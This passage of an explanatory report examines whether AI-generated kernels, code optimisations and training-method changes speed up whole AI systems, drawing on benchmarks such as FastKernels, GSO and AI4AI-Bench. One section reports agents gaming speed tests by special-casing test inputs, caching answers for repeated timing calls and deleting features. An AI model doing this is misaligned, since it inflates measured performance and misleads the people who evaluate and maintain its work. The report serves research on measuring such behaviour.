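| Quantization | CompoundingKernel | 0.910 | 9.19× | about 38× | about 4× |
| FlashInfer-Bench | *ForgeKernel* | 0.815 | 5.54× | about 29× | about 5× |

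Quantization has the highest score but still has more room for improvement than L1 or L2, because its baseline was so slow that even a 9× speed-up leaves the kernels well short of the hardware limit. Few ready-made kernels use the B200's new features for low-precision or fused operations. The figures in the last column are upper bounds, since no real kernel reaches the limit.

Matrix multiplication shows the opposite pattern. It has the lowest average score of any operation type in Amazon's results, 0.77, compared with 0.81 for attention and 0.89 for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to only a few parts of the network. But a kernel can score low even when little time is left to save. On the H100 multiplication worked out above, cuBLAS already ran at 75% of the peak rate. The agent's kernel closed only an eighth of the small remaining gap, so it would score about 0.53 while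 running at 77% of the peak.

Two systems did poorly on the same L1 problem, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. Kundu and colleagues' system reached 0.546, and Amazon's kernel was slightly slower than the baseline. Plain matrix multiplication on one chip, the operation that matters most to language models, therefore seems to have little room for further gains. There is more room in attention, low-precision work and communication between chips.

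Speed-ups on a given chip can't repeat for long. If a search doubled the speed of the leading kernels in every round, it would reach the hardware limit during the second or third round. Returns also fall well before that point. Amazon's system made 73% to 85% of its total score improvement on each board in the first 15% of its run.

Each new chip reopens the gap between kernel speed and the hardware limit. Hari and colleagues note that important new features arrive roughly every year or two, and that without AI many developers may not finish tuning for one generation before the next appears. A fast search can cut the time it takes to use a new chip well from years to weeks. But the size of each new gap depends on the chip's designers, and the search has to start mostly from scratch each time. To keep gaining on the same chip, an AI system would have to change the calculation itself, as the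 Muon kernels did, or use numbers with fewer bits where the model can tolerate it.

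## Do faster kernels make whole AI systems faster?

Even a kernel that reached the hardware limit would save only part of the time its own operation takes, and most operations account for a small share of a training run. In the best-known example, which Google published in May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had made one of Gemini's matrix multiplication kernels 23% faster, and that this had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it had slightly sped up the training of its own underlying model.

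### Working back from 1%

Amdahl's law gives the time saved from a part's share of the job and its speed-up. Rearranged, it gives the share:

s = time saved ÷ (1 − 1/σ)

If "23% faster" means a speed-up of 1.23×, the kernel's running time fell by 18.7%. For that to cut Gemini's training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time (0.01 ÷ 0.187). If "23% faster" means 23% less running time, the share was about 4%. The 1% is probably rounded, so the true share could be from 3% to 8%.

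Cutting this kernel's running time to zero would therefore have shortened training by about 5%, and AlphaEvolve achieved roughly a fifth of that. To shorten training by 10%, Google would need the same 1.23× speed-up on kernels that together take up more than half of the training time.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel that computes attention in small blocks to avoid storing a large intermediate table in the GPU's main memory. Google did not say how much faster this made any complete model, or whether it had put the new version into use.

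A third result from 2025 is a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Borg, the Google system that decides which machine in a data centre runs each job. When jobs fit a machine poorly, part of it sits idle. The new rule fits more jobs on the same machines, though it doesn't make any program run faster. It recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average, and by May 2025 Google had used it for more than a year. That figure is already a share of the whole fleet, so Amdahl's law doesn't reduce it. The rule probably saves Google more computing than the kernel does, since Gemini's training is only one of the jobs the fleet runs.

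### Google's later results

Novikov and colleagues published an update in May 2026. That July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), two Google Cloud employees, added customers' results in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The table lists the results that concern speed, efficiency or hardware.

| Where | Gain | In use? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
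| Arithmetic circuit in Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | No figure | Yes, in the next generation's silicon | Google |
| Rules for what a cache should discard | Two days of search instead of months of work | Not stated | Google |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% lower ratio of data written to data requested | Implied | Google |
| New compiler strategies | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | Not stated | Google |
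| A large transformer at the payments company Klarna | Training speed doubled | Not stated | Klarna |
| Models of the forces between atoms at Schrödinger | About 4× in both training and use | Not stated | Schrödinger |
| Forecasting software at Kinaxis | Over 90% less running time on benchmark data | Early tests | Kinaxis |
| JetBrains' programming tools | 15% to 20% better performance | Not stated | JetBrains |

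Neither post from Google gave a new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% figure from 2025 is still the main evidence on that point. Everyone in the last column measured their own software, and the customers' baselines aren't described in enough detail to judge how much room they left for improvement.

In the most striking result for a whole training job, AlphaEvolve doubled the speed of Klarna's pipeline after trying nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks. Klarna's engineers credit the gain to "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried", so the search changed the model as well as the code that runs it, which may explain why the gain was so large. AlphaEvolve also had an easier target at Klarna than with Gemini, whose training code Google's specialists had been tuning for years.

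### FastKernels: putting generated kernels into complete models

*FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough independent test. Its 384 tasks come from 47 model architectures, including language models, image generators, speech models, robot controllers and recommenders. The tasks are 108 single operations, 155 fused operations, 74 layers or similar blocks, and the 47 complete models. Larger tasks call smaller ones, as in real software. The baselines are the kernels shipped with production software such as vLLM, a popular program for serving language models.

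Five agents wrote kernels for 11 of the models on NVIDIA B200 chips. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. KDA and AKO are harnesses that did well in a kernel-writing contest, and both use the same Claude model as Claude Code. Dr. Kernel is a small model trained specifically to write kernels. Together the agents worked for 6,914 hours and used about 42 billion tokens.

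Each agent first wrote every kernel separately. The researchers put the ones that at least matched production speed into the complete models. When a model crashed or gave bad output, they removed the kernels responsible and tried again.

| Agent | Single operations | Fused operations | Layers | Complete models | Models that worked unchanged | Models that worked after removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
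| AKO | 1.84× | 3.35× | 6.48× | 1.15× | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| KDA | 1.64× | 2.56× | 3.05× | 1.13× | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Code | 1.81× | 2.66× | 4.74× | 1.09× | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93× | 0.59× | 0.97× | 0.98× | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Codex | 1.62× | 2.87× | 2.92× | 0.96× | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

The agents then rewrote their larger kernels to run on top of their own smaller ones. This gave the best result in the study, a 1.25× speed-up for AKO across complete models. That figure combines throughput, the amount of work a chip does per second, with latency, the time one request takes. AKO improved latency by 1.44× but throughput by only 1.08×. Throughput matters most to a company that wants to serve more users with the same chips, and no agent raised average throughput by more than 13%.

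The gains varied widely between models. They reached 2.2× on YOLOv10, which finds objects in images, and 1.7× on OpenFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. For ordinary language models, serving speed stayed within 6% of the speed with production kernels.

KDA achieved a larger gain on Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model that handles images as well as text, making it 1.14× as fast in both throughput and latency. Part of that gain may only recover speed lost between vLLM releases, because the release the study used as its reference ran this model at 0.87× the throughput of a release from four months earlier.

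KDA kept 160 of the 171 kernels in its first set and still achieved only a 1.13× speed-up, so the removed kernels don't explain why such large speed-ups became so small. Most of its fast kernels must have been for operations that take little of a model's running time. The averages in the table don't account for each operation's share of that time.

### Why kernels that passed their tests failed in real models

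Each of the five agents had two sets of kernels for 11 models, which made 110 combinations to test. Only 22 ran correctly without changes.

Oliaro and colleagues identified what was wrong with 245 of the kernels they removed. About half (127) crashed when the model ran them, often on input sizes that the tests of individual kernels had never included. Another 84 were incompatible with PyTorch's compiler, which has to trace a model's code before it can optimise it and can't trace the raw C++ code that some of the kernels called. Other kernels were written for a fixed batch size, although a server's batch size varies as requests arrive.

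Another 27 ran but gave wrong outputs. Some sets of kernels passed every separate test but still made the model's output unusable. One set made the image generator FLUX produce textures with no picture in them.

Generated kernels also interfered with one another. Of 71 layer kernels that had at least matched production speed, 26 gave wrong results when they called the same agent's smaller kernels, including 13 of Codex's 18. A layer kernel can depend on details of the code it calls, such as how that code arranges numbers in memory, so replacing the code can break it. Combining kernels also reduced speed. By itself, Claude Code's version of the main part of YOLOv10 was 30.3 times as fast as the production code, but it was only 7.2 times as fast with the agent's other kernels in place.

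Writing the kernels in order, from small to large, fixed much of this. The agents produced 80 correct layer kernels that were at least as fast as the production code, compared with 45 when they wrote the kernels separately and combined them afterwards.

Reliability changed the ranking of the agents. Claude Code matched or beat KDA on separate kernels of every size, but on complete models KDA scored 1.11 and Claude Code only 0.35. The score multiplies speed by correctness and by the share of models that work, averaged over types of model. The two agents were almost equally fast, but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's worked in only six. KDA adds a planning step and has a second AI model review the code, and these steps seem to have raised its score more than faster kernels would have. Dr. Kernel's first set came fourth out of ten on this score, even though it made the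 models slightly slower, because it broke so few of them.

These failure rates are probably higher than a company would see. The agents could run only the separate kernel tests, so they never learned that their kernels had crashed a model. An engineer would send the error message back and ask for a repair. The study also covers only the use of trained models. Faster kernels might help training more or less, because it has other bottlenecks.

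It also leaves out evolutionary search, the method behind AlphaEvolve. Oliaro and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve was not publicly available in a form they could use, and that the open alternative, OpenEvolve, would have exceeded their budget because it has to compile and time a whole population of kernels in every generation. They cite a report by AKO's developers that search methods did far worse than coding agents in the kernel-writing contest. Still, the study doesn't show how much a long evolutionary search would speed up a complete model.

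### How much running time new kernels can reach

Agarwal and colleagues measured where complete models spend their time, then estimated how much of that time AI-generated kernels could save. They treated matrix multiplication, FlashAttention and NVIDIA's convolution kernels as already optimal. Their "addressable fraction" is the share of time spent on other calculations, such as normalisation, softmax and table lookups. They counted copying and rearranging data as overhead.

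| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| The same model in training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Recommender in training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| Recommender in use | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |

The larger language model has a smaller addressable share because its matrix multiplications are bigger. The share for ResNet-50, an image classifier, was closer to the recommender's, at 46.1% in use and 55.3% in training.

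In training, the 14-billion-parameter model spent another 18.2% of its time updating its weights. This step has to read each weight and its correction, then write the new weight, which moves 88 billion bytes in all. At the speed the chip's memory can realistically sustain, moving that much data should take about 59 milliseconds. The step took 56, so a new kernel can't speed it up much unless it moves less data.

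The last column is a projection, not a measurement. To make it, Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 test problems based on recommenders and had a model write kernels for them. Five of the 12 kernels beat the best baseline, with a median speed-up of 1.552×. For the recommender in use, the expected saving is then

0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.63%

where 0.417 is the share of kernels that won. All the other projections use the same two results, including those for language models, even though the kernels came from recommender problems. With the results from ordinary single operations (22 wins out of 56, with a median of 1.235×), the saving for the largest language model would be about 0.67%, half the published figure.

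The projection for recommenders is also fragile, because it depends heavily on whether a single lookup kernel, which takes 37.4% of the running time, can be improved. The largest win among the 12 problems, at 6.917×, came from one kernel that replaced eight separate table lookups and the step that joined their results. The gain from this change could be far more than 8.63% for a recommender that makes many lookups, or almost nothing for one whose lookup is already well tuned.

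### Are matrix multiplication and attention already optimal?

The low figures for language models depend mainly on the assumption that nobody can speed up the kernels that take 80% to 86% of the running time. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this assumption. They sorted kernels by name, so any kernel from NVIDIA's matrix library counted as optimal, whatever its speed.

AlphaEvolve's results count against the assumption, because they show that two kernels experts had already worked on were not optimal. AlphaEvolve sped up matrix multiplication by 23%, and *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* describes the baseline as rules designed by experts. It also sped up FlashAttention, one of the kernels that Agarwal and colleagues ruled out by name, by up to 32.5%.

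Gains elsewhere can be larger. In *JAXBench* (2026), a test of AI-written kernels for Google's TPUs, the best attention kernel was 4.54 times as fast as the version from Google's XLA compiler. XLA is a general-purpose compiler, so the result is weak evidence of how AI-written kernels compare with ones that specialists have tuned by hand. But it does show that an operation can be close to optimal on one chip and far from it on another.

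The best-tuned NVIDIA kernels leave much less room for improvement. The agent described in the previous section beat cuBLAS on an H100 by only 3.2%. If that gain applied to all of the 85.9% of time that Agarwal and colleagues set aside, it would save about 2.7% of total time, twice what they projected from all the other operations. A 1.23× speed-up across the same 85.9% would save 16%.

Google's result doesn't imply a 16% saving in training time, because the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved took only about 5% of that time. Nobody outside Google knows whether AlphaEvolve failed to improve Gemini's other matrix multiplications or Google never used it on them. For language models on common NVIDIA chips, a saving of a few per cent seems more likely than either 1% or 16%.

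### Larger gains in Meta's recommenders

Meta uses a search system called KernelEvolve to write kernels for the models that choose its ads. The system arranges candidate kernels in a tree, profiles them and records what has worked. It also gives the language model manuals for MTIA, Meta's own AI chips, because code for them is not in any public model's training data. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), the system's kernels run 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch baselines, and Meta uses them in hundreds of models.

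Meta has also published figures for two complete models. Its engineering blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that new kernels raised the throughput of its Andromeda model by more than 60% on NVIDIA chips, and the training throughput of another ads model by more than 25% on MTIA. Meta (2024) describes Andromeda as its system for retrieval, which narrows a huge pool of ads to a shortlist. The baseline for Andromeda already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' libraries.

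A 60% rise in throughput means the same work takes about 37.5% less time. By Amdahl's law, the kernels that Meta replaced must have taken at least that share of the original running time. This would be impossible in the largest language model that Agarwal and colleagues profiled if only the addressable 8.9% could change, but it is quite possible in their recommender. If KernelEvolve worked on 58.2% of Andromeda's running time, it would have needed to speed up that part by about 2.8× on average, which is well within the range Meta reports for single kernels.

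Meta's gain is still more than four times what Agarwal and colleagues projected for a recommender. This may be partly because KernelEvolve tries hundreds of candidates for a kernel, while the projection is based on 12 quick problems. Meta may also have had more room for improvement than its description of the baseline suggests. Outsiders can't check, because Meta hasn't published the batch sizes, the list of replaced kernels or a breakdown of the running time.

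New kernels can also speed up recommenders in a way that Amdahl's law doesn't account for. Meta's ad models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, such as sorting numbers into ranges or turning long lists of identifiers into table positions. If one of these has no kernel for a particular chip, Meta may have to run that step on a separate group of ordinary processors and send the results over a network. In one case, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds to each request, when the limit was less than 100. A new kernel can remove that delay by letting the whole model run in one place, even if the kernel is no faster than the code it replaces.

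### Small gains in language-model software

The gap between kernel speed-ups and whole-system speed-ups is easier to see in language models, because some of the code is public. In *Kernel-Smith*, Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to improve kernels within an evolutionary search. They offered two of its kernels to open-source projects that serve language models, and both projects accepted them.

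The kernel for SGLang prepares bookkeeping data before each attention step. Tested on its own, it was 4.78 times as fast as the old code. The proposal to merge it into SGLang reported tests of 24 combinations of batch size and text length with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In 21 of them, the new kernel cut the total time by between 0.1% and 0.9%. In two others it cut the time by 1.02% and 1.75%, and in the last it increased the time by 0.35%. The results vary by about as much as the effect being measured, and the published table doesn't show how much the timings vary between repeated runs of the same code.

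The kernel for LMDeploy selects which parts of a mixture-of-experts model process each token. It was 1.36 times as fast as the code it replaced, and it raised the throughput of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 1.85% to 3.00%. The same backward calculation suggests that the SGLang operation took less than 1% of the running time in a typical test, while the LMDeploy one took roughly 7% to 11%. The LMDeploy kernel therefore improved overall performance several times as much as the SGLang kernel, despite its smaller speed-up.

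*AutoKernel* moves on to another kernel once the current one is twice as fast, since that already saves half the time that speeding it up could ever save. It also moves on after two hours, after five failed changes in a row, or when the kernel reaches 90% of the chip's peak speed.

Engineers at Alibaba built Atrex-Bench around the same idea. The benchmark, introduced in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, takes its problems from recordings of real work on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. It has 30 operations in 440 sizes, drawn from about 20 deployed models, and weights each operation by the time it takes in production. Five operations make up about 64% of the total weight, and one form of attention alone makes up 36%.

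Weighting operations by importance changes which agent looks best. On the typical operation, Claude Opus 4.7's kernels ran at 0.99× the speed of Alibaba's production kernels, and GPT-5.5's at 0.85×. With the weighting, though, GPT-5.5 averaged 10.7% of the hardware limit and Opus 4.7 averaged 5.9%. Opus did well on operations that mostly move data but very badly on those that need a lot of arithmetic, which include the heaviest ones in production.

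None of the six models tested beat the production kernels on the typical operation. The test was hard because the agents had to use FlyDSL, a programming language that barely appears in their training data. Alibaba's team then built an agent with a library of reference kernels and optimisation advice. In a smaller trial, it wrote kernels for two attention operations that ran faster than the hand-tuned production versions. This is further evidence that production attention kernels aren't always optimal, at least on the less common chip the team used. If attention takes 36% of the running time, even a 1.2× speed-up there would save 6% of the total. However, the team measured the kernels separately, so it isn't known whether a working server would see the same gain.

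### What a 1% saving is worth

A 1% saving matters to a company that runs the same code on very many chips. A training run that used 10,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $48 million, so a kernel that cut the cost by 1% would save $480,000, and it would save money again on every later run that used it. Some searches cost a few dollars per kernel, so thousands of failed attempts would still be a good investment. Meta's ad-ranking models run in data centres that use hundreds of megawatts, and the company values marginal kernel improvements at millions of dollars.

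The same kernel would not be worth using for a laboratory with eight chips. Someone has to check the new code, merge it and maintain it as the surrounding software changes. Some generated kernels run to thousands of lines, so the labour could easily cost more than the chip time saved.

A change that saves a lot of money may save little time. In the example above, the run would end one day sooner. If AlphaEvolve had sped up every part of Gemini's training by 1.23×, rather than just one kernel, training would have taken about 19% less time. That would be very valuable to Google, but using about 23% more chips would have a similar effect.

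### What would settle the question

A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same chips, once with all the AI-written kernels and once with the best alternatives, and compare the chip-hours used. Both runs should use the same numerical precision and continue until the models predict equally well, because a slightly less accurate kernel could make each step faster but require more steps. Training repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, so a short run would give a good estimate of the speed, and a longer one would show whether the new kernels harm learning.

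For models in use, the test could replay a day of real requests and count how many each chip can serve within a fixed delay. Oliaro and colleagues already do something similar. They also run the unchanged model a second time in a fresh process to measure how much its outputs vary on their own. Repeating the timings in the same way would help distinguish gains as small as SGLang's from normal variation.

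Choosing which kernels to compare against is harder, because production software keeps improving. Oliaro and colleagues compared two vLLM releases 127 days apart on 13 models. On B200 chips, the typical model's throughput rose by 7%, about as much as the best gain any agent achieved on an ordinary language model. One model, gpt-oss-120b, became 2.8 times as fast as support for its 4-bit numbers matured. A kernel that beats today's version by 5% might therefore be slower than the production version within months. The fairest comparison is with the code that engineers would have had by the same date without the AI system. That code is increasingly hard to find, because many of those engineers now use AI to write their kernels too.

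## Do the gains extend to ordinary software and to training methods?

A kernel is short, does one job and comes with a clear test. An ordinary software project can have thousands of functions, and anyone trying to speed it up must first find the slow ones. Training methods are even harder to improve, because a change that speeds up training can also make the model worse. Gains in both areas matter for compounding because AI development involves far more code than kernels.

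### Matching experts on real software

Three benchmarks test whether agents can speed up open-source projects. Each is built from past changes that programmers made to speed up a project. The agent gets the code from before the change, and the programmer's version shows how large a speed-up is possible.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks in which an AI agent tries to make existing code faster. The tasks come from ten projects, and about two thirds are from NumPy and pandas, two popular Python libraries for working with numbers and tables. A language model searched the projects' histories for changes meant to improve speed. It then wrote tests that timed the code on realistic work and compared its outputs before and after each change. The researchers kept the changes that brought a large gain on several tests and removed unreliable tasks by hand. For each task, the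 agent gets the code from before the change and one of the tests, and has three hours to make the code faster. The developers' original changes average 108 lines, and about 60% of the tasks need edits in a language other than Python, such as C.

An agent succeeds if its code gives the right outputs and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's. To combine several tests, the researchers use the harmonic mean, which is n ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + ... + 1/sₙ) for n speed-ups, so a large gain on one test can't hide a serious slowdown on another. If an agent makes one test run 1,000 times as fast and another a tenth as fast, the geometric mean is 10×, but the harmonic mean is only 0.2×.

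When the benchmark launched in May 2025, no agent succeeded on more than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt. The best one, based on Claude 4, wrote correct code for 70% of them, but the code was rarely fast enough. Ten attempts per task raised the success rate of two weaker models to about 15%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached only 5.7% on a single attempt even when the researchers gave it a written plan of the expert's solution, so it had difficulties beyond finding the right idea.

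Scores have risen quickly since then. In late 2025 the benchmark's team announced that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25% (GSO, 2025). Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.2% for GPT-5.5, both released in 2026.

*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 140 tasks from nine projects, selected from more than 100,000 proposed changes. It estimates the share of running time saved cautiously, by shortening the old code's recorded times by 1%, then 2%, and so on, until a statistical test no longer shows that the new code is faster. By this measure, the experts saved 10.85% on average and the best agent saved 2.26%. That agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

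*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three benchmarks, with 498 tasks. For each task, it times the code on one workload and checks it with the project's own tests, which the agent has to find for itself. The score is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's. If the expert made the code 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 15 models tested, with an overall score of 0.225.

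The agent didn't necessarily achieve a fifth of the expert's speed-up on a typical task, because the overall score is again a harmonic mean and broken code counts as if the agent had changed nothing. Suppose an agent matches the expert on nine tasks and fails on the tenth, where the expert's speed-up was 100×. Its scores are nine 1s and one 0.01, and their harmonic mean is 10 ÷ (9 + 100), or about 0.09. A few failures on tasks with large expert speed-ups can make the overall score low even when the agent does well on the rest. Even so, Ma and colleagues found that most of the agents' correct changes left the code slower than the experts' changes did.

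The rise in *GSO* scores is good evidence that agents can now speed up ordinary software as well as kernels. But the experts' changes are public, and a model may have seen some of them in training. Shetty and colleagues argued in 2025 that scores were too low for this to matter. That argument is weaker now that agents solve over 40% of the tasks. *GSO* also tests agents only on code that an expert has already found a way to improve. If maintainers have just finished tuning a project, an agent might find no further improvements, or might break something while looking for them.

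### Wrong functions and saved answers

Many of the failures on *GSO* began with a wrong diagnosis of why the code was slow. For example, Claude 3.5 tried to speed up a NumPy function that counts characters by splitting the work among several processes, but starting the processes took more time than splitting the work saved. After several failed attempts, the model concluded that NumPy was already fast enough and stopped, although an expert had found a way to make the function faster.

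Other agents found the code that needed changing but avoided the difficult edit. One task concerned a subtraction routine that NumPy implements in C. The o4-mini agent looked through the C files but, instead of editing them, tried to replace the routine with a Python function. With ten attempts per task, this model solved 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4.0% of the rest. Claude 3.5 edited C more readily, but in one image library it made memory-address errors that crashed the program. It also added a compiler setting for faster code to a project that already used optimised builds.

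Agents also wrote shortcuts for the inputs in the test they had been given, although the prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, told them not to "overoptimize for just the specific inputs". One agent rewrote a date-formatting function to handle monthly dates in the default format quickly and call the old code for everything else. Ma and colleagues saw agents do the same on their tasks and call this convenience bias. Such code may be correct, but it helps few users and adds a special case for maintainers to look after.

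The worst shortcuts are hacks. As with kernels, some agents save, or cache, a result and return the saved copy when the test repeats the call. Caching is legitimate in programs that repeat the same calls, but a speed test repeats them only to get a reliable timing.

To measure how common such hacks were, Shetty and Jain (2025) showed GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change and the agent's change, asked it several times whether the agent had cheated, and took the majority answer. On average, about 30% of a model's solutions were hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. Some agents had deleted features to save time. The rule that code must reach 95% of the expert's speed excludes many of these attempts, because crude tricks often aren't fast enough.

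The GSO leaderboard now has a second column that excludes detected hacks. The scores of 44.1% and 40.2% may still include hacks, since Stanford AIMS Lab describes them as results of the speed and correctness tests. Its list also ranks o3, in whose solutions Shetty and Jain found hacks especially often, well above the newer GPT-5.

Some agents beat the experts with legitimate optimisations. In one task, o4-mini rewrote the code that reads image files so that it read only the essential information instead of decompressing every frame. The work then grew in proportion to the number of frames rather than the square of that number. The expert had only added a simple check.

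### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

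Anthropic warns that these are not real-world training speed-ups, because so much depends on the starting code. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, reports in its August 2026 study *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that the test also runs on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. A large training run has many bottlenecks that this kind of test can't include, such as communication between thousands of chips.

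The comparison between models is more useful, because they all started from the same code. It shows a very large increase in skill within a year. The comparison with people is less clear, because a researcher who reaches a 4× speed-up in a day might get much further in a week, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

### Small models with large communities

Public contests to train small language models better show what happens when the starting code is already good. In the best known, the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) as quickly as possible. METR (2026) calculates that successive records made this run 31 times as fast. It attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to adaptations of known ideas, and 1.6 to inventions.

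These factors multiply, so importing and adapting existing ideas, without inventing anything, could have given a speed-up of about 20×. That is encouraging for AI agents, which can draw on a great deal of published work. But the easy imports came early, and inventions made up a third of the records between January 2025 and March 2026, compared with one of the first 20.

In June 2026 the start-up Recursive reported results on two such contests in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Its system runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones and checks whether apparent gains come from luck or reward hacking.

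The first contest grew out of NanoChat, a small language-model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Each candidate gets five minutes of training on one GPU. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Dozens of people using hundreds of agents had already worked on the problem together. Recursive removed some minor hacks from their best program, ran it with ten different random starts and got an average of 0.9372. Its own system reached 0.9109. The community's best program needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match the result of Karpathy's original overnight search.

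Recursive also started a search from a plain, untuned model, which scored 1.059. The system lowered the score to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. The company concedes that the language models behind the system may have learned many of the techniques before the search began.

On the NanoGPT speedrun, the system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a 1.03× speed-up on code that many people had spent a long time improving. Much of the gap between this and Anthropic's 52× arises because Anthropic's starting code was less optimised. The code that trains leading models is closer to the speedrun code in how well tuned it already is.

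Prime Intellect tested 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents could change the method of updating the model's weights, but had no internet access. Each had eight H200 chips, and the longest run lasted more than eight days. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

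Fewer steps don't always mean less time, because a more complicated update can make each step slower. The ranking is also noisy, since two runs of the same model typically finished 54 steps apart after a day. Prime Intellect continued only the best of several runs, which favours lucky ones. Still, variation of that size can't explain most of Fable 5's gain of 564 steps.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model proposed the same successful ideas, all similar to published ones, and the best models did better because they tested these ideas more carefully. They repeated experiments with borderline results, kept small gains that might add up, and retried ideas that had failed in an earlier version of the program. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful change because of bugs it had introduced.

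OpenAI uses a smaller test of the same kind to assess its models' ability to do AI research. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol included the timed version of the speedrun, using a single H100 for less than a day.

### Whether the improvements hold at larger sizes

A training method that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one 500 times as large. Latent Space, a newsletter, describes one of the few tests of this. Karpathy let an agent make about 700 changes to a 12-layer NanoChat model. About 20 of them helped, and these also helped a 24-layer model. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speed-up of about 1.12×.

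That is a real transfer to a larger model, but one that is still tiny by current standards. None of Recursive's benchmarks involves training a large model, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods found in speedruns would work at scale.

A research project at Anthropic gives a reason for caution, because the method its AI agents developed did not transfer cleanly to the models the company deploys. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than the weak model alone, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

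The public evidence that agents can discover better training methods is limited to small models. Google's 1% saving in Gemini's training time, described in the previous section, involved a leading model, but it came from a faster kernel rather than a better training method.

### Changing how a model learns

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that compounding would have to come from training methods, because kernels can't run faster than the chip allows and good training text is running out. A better learning method, they say, makes every later training run more productive, including the one that produces the next agent. But training methods could have limits too, and the benchmark tests only one round of improvement, so it can't show how soon those limits would appear.

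Their benchmark has ten research projects, each with a different kind of training method. An agent has four hours with one B300 chip to rewrite the method, and can check its ideas with a quick test. The researchers then run its code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model on a test the agent never had access to.

A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original method scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. If an agent improves on the original, then

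score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the gap between the original and a perfect result that the agent closed)

One task is to remove many of a language model's weights while doing as little damage as possible. Perplexity measures the damage: it is 1 for a model that predicts text perfectly and rises as predictions get worse. The original method gives a perplexity of 53.4. An agent that lowers this to 16.2 closes 30% of the gap to 1 on a logarithmic scale and scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

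Chi and colleagues tested six AI systems in a total of 290 runs at various levels of reasoning effort. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 runs (43%), the agent ended with a worse method than the one it started with.

Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. For each task, the table shows the original result, the best result, and how many of the 29 runs beat the original after rounding.

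| Task | Measure | Original | Best run | Runs that beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to write code | Problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 2 |
| Learning mathematics from another model | Problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 5 |
| Training a model to judge answers | Accuracy | 74.9% | 77.1% | 8 |
| Generating molecules | Prediction error (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 11 |
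| Reinforcement learning for images | Automatic beauty score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 17 |
| Reinforcement learning for a multi-step puzzle | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 17 |
| Learning from preferences | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 22 |
| Making a model forget | Balanced score | 0.887 | 1.03 | 24 |
| Removing weights | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 27 |
| Averaging 72 image classifiers | Accuracy | 68.6% | 70.1% | 28 |

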